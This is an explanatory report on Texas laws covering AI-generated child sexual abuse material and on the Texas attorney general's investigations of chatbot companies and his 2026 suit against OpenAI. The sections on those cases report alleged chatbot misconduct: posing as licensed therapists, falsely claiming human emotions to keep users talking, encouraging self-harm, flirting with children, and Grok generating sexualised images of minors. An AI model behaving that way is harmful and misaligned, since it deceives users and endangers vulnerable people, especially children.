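If the man had shared the third image, he could have faced charges even in August 2023. The state's general obscenity law, section 43.23, already banned promoting obscene images, with a higher penalty if they were virtually indistinguishable from images of a child. For images of invented children, the 2025 laws added a ban on possession and, if the images are realistic, a ban that does not depend on obscenity.

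### Civil duties for companies

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, also in force since 1 September 2025, applies to businesses that offer the public a website tool or an app for making sexual images of recognisable people. Such a business must make sure that its users are adults and that anyone whose face and body serve as a source is at least 18 and has consented. A business is exempt from both duties if its terms prohibit such material and it takes technical steps to limit it, such as filtering. The bill sets no standard for how well those steps must work, so a large general-purpose service with imperfect filters could probably claim the exemption.

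The attorney general enforces these duties by suing businesses believed to be knowingly violating them, under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1181*, the 2023 age-verification law that HB 581 amends. A court can impose up to $10,000 a day for breaking the age-check rules, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access to sexual material as a result. No listed penalty clearly covers a failure to obtain consent, so the attorney general might only be able to get a court order to stop that violation.

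The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since 1 January 2026, covers the AI systems themselves. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* bars anyone from developing or distributing a system "with the sole intent" of producing or distributing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The word "sole" makes the ban very narrow, because a developer whose image generator has any other genuine purpose does not break it, however often users abuse the product. The act also protects developers from liability for what other people do with their systems.

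Two other bans in TRAIGA concern what a system communicates. The first prohibits intentionally developing or distributing a system that describes sexual conduct in text conversations while imitating a child. The second prohibits developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. These bans are closer to the later complaints about chatbots than anything in the 2023 letter was. Both require proof of intent, which is hard to find when a chatbot says something its maker did not plan.

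Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA. The office must first give written notice and wait 60 days, and it cannot sue if the company fixes the problem and documents the fix by then. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. It seems odd to offer a grace period to someone who built a system solely to make CSAM, although a local prosecutor could still charge that person under the Penal Code.

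### What the attorney general can prosecute

The Texas constitution leaves criminal trials mainly to county and district attorneys. In State v. Stephens (2021), the Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, held that the legislature could not empower the attorney general to prosecute election crimes without a local prosecutor's consent. The attorney general's office can help when a local prosecutor asks, including by trying the case. It also employs police officers who investigate crimes against children, but another prosecutor normally has to bring the charges they recommend.

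SB 20 and SB 1621 did not change this, so Paxton could not start a case alone under the Texas laws closest to what the letter requested. He could act independently in civil court under HB 581, TRAIGA, the general consumer protection law called the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), and the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act), which sets duties for online services towards known minors. These civil laws are all aimed at companies rather than people who collect images.

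The August 2026 survey by the National Association of Attorneys General discusses the Texas statutes but describes no Texas prosecution for AI-generated CSAM. The survey covered laws rather than cases, so such prosecutions may well exist.

### The other states

By July 2026 at least 30 states had amended their child pornography statutes to expressly cover AI-generated content, according to the same survey. Other counts differ because they measure different things. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) cites a count by MultiState, a government relations firm, of 28 states that had banned creating AI-generated CSAM. The advocacy group Enough Abuse counts 45 states because it includes laws on computer-generated images in general. Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) lists every state except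 Ohio and New Mexico, but deepfake laws often protect adults without covering images of invented children.

Some time after California changed its law in September 2024, States Newsroom reported that Enough Abuse had counted 37 states with such laws, more than half of which had acted within the previous year. These recent laws followed both the letter and the public release of image generators, and the timing alone cannot show which mattered more. Missouri and Wyoming criminalised computer-generated child pornography before either, in 2006 and 2007.

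Legislators have mostly used three tests, sometimes in combination. HB 2700 covered pictures made using a real, recognisable child's image. This is the safest approach constitutionally, but it misses invented children. Alabama and Arkansas, like SB 1621, require the image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor. California's wording, "what appears to be a person under 18", is looser. An obscenity test, as in SB 20 and the federal section 1466A, can cover drawings and invented children, but prosecutors must persuade a jury that the material is obscene.

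North Dakota made a simpler change than Texas. In 2025 its legislature expanded the definition of a minor to include a computer-generated one, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), so the existing possession offence now covers images of both real and computer-generated children. Texas kept the offences separate and set a lower starting penalty for generated images. If a court struck down the Texas offence for computer-generated children, the one for real children would remain in force.

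Wyoming made it a crime to develop an AI system designed to produce CSAM, while Texas's TRAIGA treats this as a civil violation. However, NAAG credits Texas with being the first state to regulate the material used to train a model as well as the images it produces.

### The free speech objections

The loudest objection to SB 20 came from comics readers and publishers. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund pointed out in its *Legal update* (2025) that the bill, though presented as a response to AI, also covers "a cartoon or animation" made without AI. The fund was particularly worried about erotic manga, whose stylised adult characters people often mistake for children, and wrote that it had dealt with officials who regarded all manga as child pornography.

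Pete Flores, the Republican senator who led the bill, told the hearing that offenders often use such materials to groom children, and he cited the Supreme Court's 1982 ruling on child pornography, Texas Scorecard reported. That ruling does not answer the fund's objection, because a cartoon need not involve a real child. A better defence of SB 20 is that it applies only to obscene material, and a comic with serious artistic value is not obscene, however explicit. That should protect most published manga at trial, but a bookseller cannot know in advance what a jury will decide and risks a felony charge by guessing wrong.

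SB 1621 attracted less protest but looks more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Like the federal ban that the Supreme Court struck down in *Ashcroft*, its offence for computer-generated children has no obscenity requirement. The Texas offence is narrower than that ban because it covers only images virtually indistinguishable from real ones. But unlike the federal provision of 2003, it has no defence for people who can prove that no actual minor was involved. SB 20 has a smaller problem, which is that its ban on possession may not be enforceable inside the home if other courts follow *Anderegg*.

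*The Emerging Danger of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a law review article, argues that the existence of CSAM is harmful no matter how it was made, and that child pornography statutes should therefore cover fully generated images. This argument contradicts the reasoning in *Ashcroft*, so only the Supreme Court could accept it in full.

Hayes (2026), in *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reported that an advocate in Missouri feared *Anderegg* would complicate investigations there, although the ruling does not bind Missouri, which is in a different federal circuit.

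The age checks in HB 581 have stronger legal support. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, which Paxton's office had defended. The ruling did not address AI tools or the duty to obtain consent from the people depicted. NAAG's survey reports no decision on any of the 2025 Texas laws and describes judicial guidance on the new state statutes as "sparse".

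## Texas investigations and lawsuits over chatbots and minors, 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and October 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened two investigations that covered chatbot companies, then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He relied on civil laws about deceptive marketing, children's data and parental controls. Although all three actions concerned AI and children, none centred on AI-generated CSAM, the subject of the 2023 letter. Paxton took no known action against the owner of the chatbot Grok when people used it to make sexualised images of children.

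### The civil tools

The Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) bans false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade. The attorney general can sue under it for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. A consumer who sues over a false statement must show that they relied on it and suffered harm, but the state does not have to. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) says that Texas reads the act as covering old, obscure or subjective statements, even ones that never reached a consumer.

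The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act lets the state compare a company's public claims with its product, but it sets no safety standard for chatbots. Each safety promise a company makes therefore gives the state another claim to check.

The legislature passed the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act in 2023, and most of it took effect in September 2024. A service must register users' ages before they open accounts, and it owes special duties to anyone who registers as under 18. According to a December 2024 announcement from the Texas Attorney General's Office, the service may not share, disclose or sell a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, and it must give parents tools to control the privacy settings on the child's account. Violations count as deceptive practices, so penalties under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA)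 apply.

Legislators had social media in mind, and most of the act applies only to services where users can interact with one another, create a profile and post content for others to see. That description fits Instagram better than it fits a chatbot that mostly exchanges messages with one person at a time.

Before suing, the attorney general can serve a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to hand over documents relevant to a possible violation. The company must comply or ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. A demand does not mean the company broke the law, and the office normally keeps the documents confidential. An investigation can therefore go on for years, or end, without the public hearing about it.

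### Character.AI and Meta

In December 2024 Paxton announced investigations into Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. The investigations concerned how the companies handled minors' privacy and safety under the SCOPE Act and the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which requires notice and consent when companies collect personal data. Character.AI replied that it was reviewing the announcement, took safety seriously and was adding parental controls.

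These laws treat a chatbot company much like any other online service with young users. Paxton's announcement named Character.AI first, but the duties it described concern data and parental controls, not what a chatbot might say to a child.

The second investigation, announced on 18 August 2025, did concern what chatbots say. It covered platforms including Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2025), Paxton alleged that AI chatbots impersonate licensed mental health professionals, invent qualifications and promise private counselling. He said the terms of service nonetheless let the companies log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and algorithm development.

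Paxton served civil investigative demands to find out whether the companies had broken Texas consumer protection law. The announcement referred to misleading children, but the legal theory would apply equally to an adult who mistook a chatbot for a therapist. Meta replied that it labels its chatbots as AI and tells users they are not licensed professionals. Character.AI said it reminds users that its characters are not real people.

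The August announcement described the earlier investigation of Character.AI as still open. Neither investigation is known to have led to a lawsuit against Character.AI or a settlement with it. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, October 2026) lists Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox, but not Character.AI, as the companies Paxton had sued or settled with over child safety and similar complaints in the past year. Meta is on that list, but Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes a May 2026 suit against Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp, which probably did not result from an investigation into chatbots posing as therapists.

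Of the cases against companies on Klibanoff's list, the one against Roblox is closest to the letter's subject. Paxton accused the gaming platform of misleading parents about how well it protects children from adults who seek to exploit them sexually, but the case concerns people contacting children through a game, not AI. The suit against Snap, which owns Snapchat, concerns features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. It is relevant here mainly as a model for Paxton's later suit against OpenAI, which he filed in the same county under the same two laws.

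### The suit against OpenAI

Paxton sued Altman and six OpenAI entities in Collin County district court on 23 October 2026. The 67-page petition has two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act. At the start of the petition, Paxton's lawyers say Altman remarked in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

The DTPA count alleges that ChatGPT does not behave as OpenAI says it does. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) gives the fullest account. Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of the dangers and presented ChatGPT as reliable and safe when it is unreliable and encourages self-harm. It also alleges that ChatGPT falsely claims to have human emotions in order to win users' trust and keep them talking, and that OpenAI offered content unsuitable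 for children without adequate age checks.

Paxton's lawyers describe three incidents: a teenager's death in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine two drugs, and fatal shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. All three had already led to other lawsuits, and Texas took parts of its account from those suits and from news reports. Much of the case has little to do with minors. Paxton's press release also lists as victims professionals who suffered public humiliation and users who lost critical thinking skills.

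According to Bot Mutiny, the SCOPE Act count, which concerns minors, alleges that ChatGPT's free version does not screen users by age and that the paid version asks for an age but does not check the answer. Texas also alleges that OpenAI neither verifies who a minor's parents are nor gives verified parents the tools the law requires.

The complaint about the free version looks stronger than the one about the paid version, because the act generally requires services to have users register their age, not to verify it. The lack of checks fits better under the DTPA, if OpenAI gave the impression that it kept children away from unsuitable content. OpenAI will probably also argue that ChatGPT is not the kind of social service the act covers. Texas could answer that users can share conversations, but a court would have to decide whether that is enough for the act to apply.

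Texas wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations, and counting one for each of 100,000 Texas users would make the maximum $1 billion. Texas also wants OpenAI to give up its gains. Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that Paxton wants to hold Altman personally accountable for his decisions and statements.

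The proposed injunction would matter more than the money. It would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas and from releasing any new model to Texas users unless a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed the model's safety guardrails and approved the release.

This would amount to a licensing system for one company, run by a county-level trial court. The Texas legislature put no general requirement for approval before release in TRAIGA, its 2025 AI law. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled people could order it to correct its advertising, add warnings or improve its age checks. Those remedies follow fairly directly from the alleged deception, but misleading statements about past models are a weaker basis for a veto over future ones.

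Paxton did not use TRAIGA's ban on systems meant to encourage suicide or violence, which would have required proof of intent and 60 days' notice. A case based on the same facts is much easier to bring under the DTPA, because a false claim of safety can violate that law even if nobody meant to harm users.

OpenAI did not immediately comment when Klibanoff asked about the suit. Nine days earlier, eight other states had sued the company separately over similar allegations. At the time, OpenAI told reporters that it had protections for different age groups, including parental controls, and acknowledged that no safety system was perfect. No ruling in the Texas case was publicly known by early December 2026.

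### Where the wording came from

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, almost five months before Texas did (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). In its petition, Texas attributes OpenAI's growth to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users". Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* shows that Florida had already used exactly those words. In his press release, Paxton blames a "litany of harms" on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", a sentence that ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* had already quoted from Florida's complaint.

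Texas either copied from Florida or worked from the same draft. The overlap is the clearest evidence of where the Texas case came from, although Florida brought ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and Texas brought two.

### What Texas did not join or do

A week after Paxton opened his investigation into chatbots and mental health, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI's owner and xAI, which makes Grok. Internal Meta documents had shown that the company allowed its chatbots to flirt and roleplay romantically with children as young as eight, according to *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025). The attorneys general demanded that the companies adopt policies against sexualising children and warned them, "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it".

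Texas is not on the list of signatories published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Its dispute with NAAG may be part of the reason, but Missouri, which announced its withdrawal from NAAG on the same day as Texas, did sign. Paxton had opened his own investigation into Meta's chatbots seven days earlier, but it was about fake therapists, and his announcement did not mention sexual conversations with children.

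Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (June 2026) reported that a group of attorneys general had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating. It is unclear whether Texas was part of the group.

Paxton's inaction over Grok is harder to explain. On 12 January 2026, 43 Democrats in the Texas House asked him to investigate X, the social network that includes Grok. They cited reports of about 7,750 sexualised images an hour and documented cases of Grok producing such images of minors. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas Democrats demand AG investigation into X for alleged child sex content* (2026), they wanted him to find out whether people were using X and Grok to create or distribute unlawful deepfakes and AI-generated CSAM, and whether the platform's design made this easier. They also asked for written guidance to platforms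 and a way for victims and parents to report images to the state.

One of their arguments was weak. They said that X should have to verify ages under a 2023 Texas law that covers websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. At 7,750 an hour, users would make about 186,000 sexualised images a day, surely far less than a third of what people post on a site as large as X.

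But Paxton did not need that argument to start an investigation. He could issue a civil investigative demand over a possible DTPA violation, as he had with Meta five months earlier. He had not responded publicly by the day after the letter, and in October Klibanoff wrote that Texas had "taken no action against Musk", while California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Paxton is not known to have explained why. He may have made confidential inquiries, but he usually announced his investigations of technology companies.

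Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, was a major backer of Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, and Altman is one of Musk's main competitors. Paxton sued Altman's company, OpenAI, 11 days before the election. The timing and the different treatment of the two companies invite suspicion, but they do not prove that Musk's money influenced either decision. Nine other states had already sued OpenAI, which is a less suspicious explanation for Paxton's suit.

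### Did the letter foreshadow these cases?

The letter and the Texas cases can be compared by the harm alleged, the target, the legal basis and the person in office.

| | 2023 letter | Investigations of 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI suit of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | People use AI to locate children, clone voices and make CSAM | Companies mishandle minors' data, and chatbots pose as therapists | OpenAI makes false safety claims, and its product harms users |
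| Target | No company; a request to Congress | Character.AI, Meta and other platforms | OpenAI and Altman |
| Legal basis | A proposed change to federal law on CSAM | SCOPE Act, data privacy law and DTPA | DTPA and SCOPE Act |
| Attorney general of Texas | Angela Colmenero, provisional | Paxton | Paxton |

The last two columns share only a general subject with the first. Someone who sees continuity would reply that the general subject is what matters. In 2023 the attorneys general said publicly that AI endangered children and that governments had to act quickly. When Congress did not give them what they wanted, they turned to the consumer and data laws they could already enforce. On this view, the targets and the legal basis changed because state attorneys general have civil powers over companies and, in Texas, very little power to prosecute crimes.

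The attorneys general as a group provide some evidence for this. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee said he signed the 2023 letter because officials had reacted too slowly to social media. Two years later he helped lead the letter to AI companies, in which the attorneys general acknowledged the same failure and promised not to repeat it. The 2023 letter also has a small link to the Texas cases. The first harm it lists is that someone could use AI to work out where a child is, and the SCOPE Act limits how companies share children's personal information.

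The argument is much weaker for Texas. Paxton did not sign the 2023 letter, the June 2024 letter supporting the commission that the 2023 letter had requested, or the August 2025 letter to companies. The legislature passed the SCOPE Act before the 2023 letter went out, and the DTPA is decades older, so he could have brought the same cases even if nobody had written to Congress. In his August 2025 announcement, Paxton presented the investigation as part of his own work on AI companies and the SCOPE Act.

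Attorneys general from all 50 states signed the letter, including those who later sued OpenAI and those who did not, so Texas's signature does not help predict what the state did later.

Grok is the best test of whether the letter expressed a lasting priority of the Texas attorney general's office. Users had made sexualised images of children with it, which was the letter's main concern, and Texas had passed new laws on such images only months earlier. Paxton instead pursued OpenAI over claims about reliability, self-harm and parental controls. The letter shows that concern about AI and children was widespread by 2023, but it foreshadowed the Texas cases only in the sense that it came before them.

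### A new attorney general

Paxton lost the Senate race on 3 November 2026. The same day, Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator and corporate litigator from Dallas, beat the Republican Mayes Middleton by more than five percentage points in the race to succeed Paxton as attorney general. Johnson takes over in January 2027 and will be the first Democrat to hold the office in almost 30 years.

Since the election, Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen cases. *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026), a Gilmer Mirror article carrying a Texas Tribune interview, names dropped cases involving nonprofits and doctors accused of mailing abortion pills. Johnson called the dropped cases "bogus" and "political stunts". The OpenAI suit has not been confirmed as still pending, but it does not resemble those cases.

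*Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits. Johnson has named consumer protection as one of his most urgent priorities and said that Paxton neglected it. That makes him more likely to keep a DTPA case about child safety than to drop it, though he may not want to keep its request that a court approve every new model.

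Johnson, who campaigned against corruption in state government, may also take an interest in who is running the case. Paxton hired outside lawyers for it, including Tony Buzbee, who defended him in his 2023 impeachment proceedings.

Johnson has no political obligation to Musk. Talking Points Memo's *New Dem Texas AG Campaigned on Investigating Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he campaigned on investigating whether Musk had received preferential access to state contracts. Johnson is not known to have promised an investigation of Grok.
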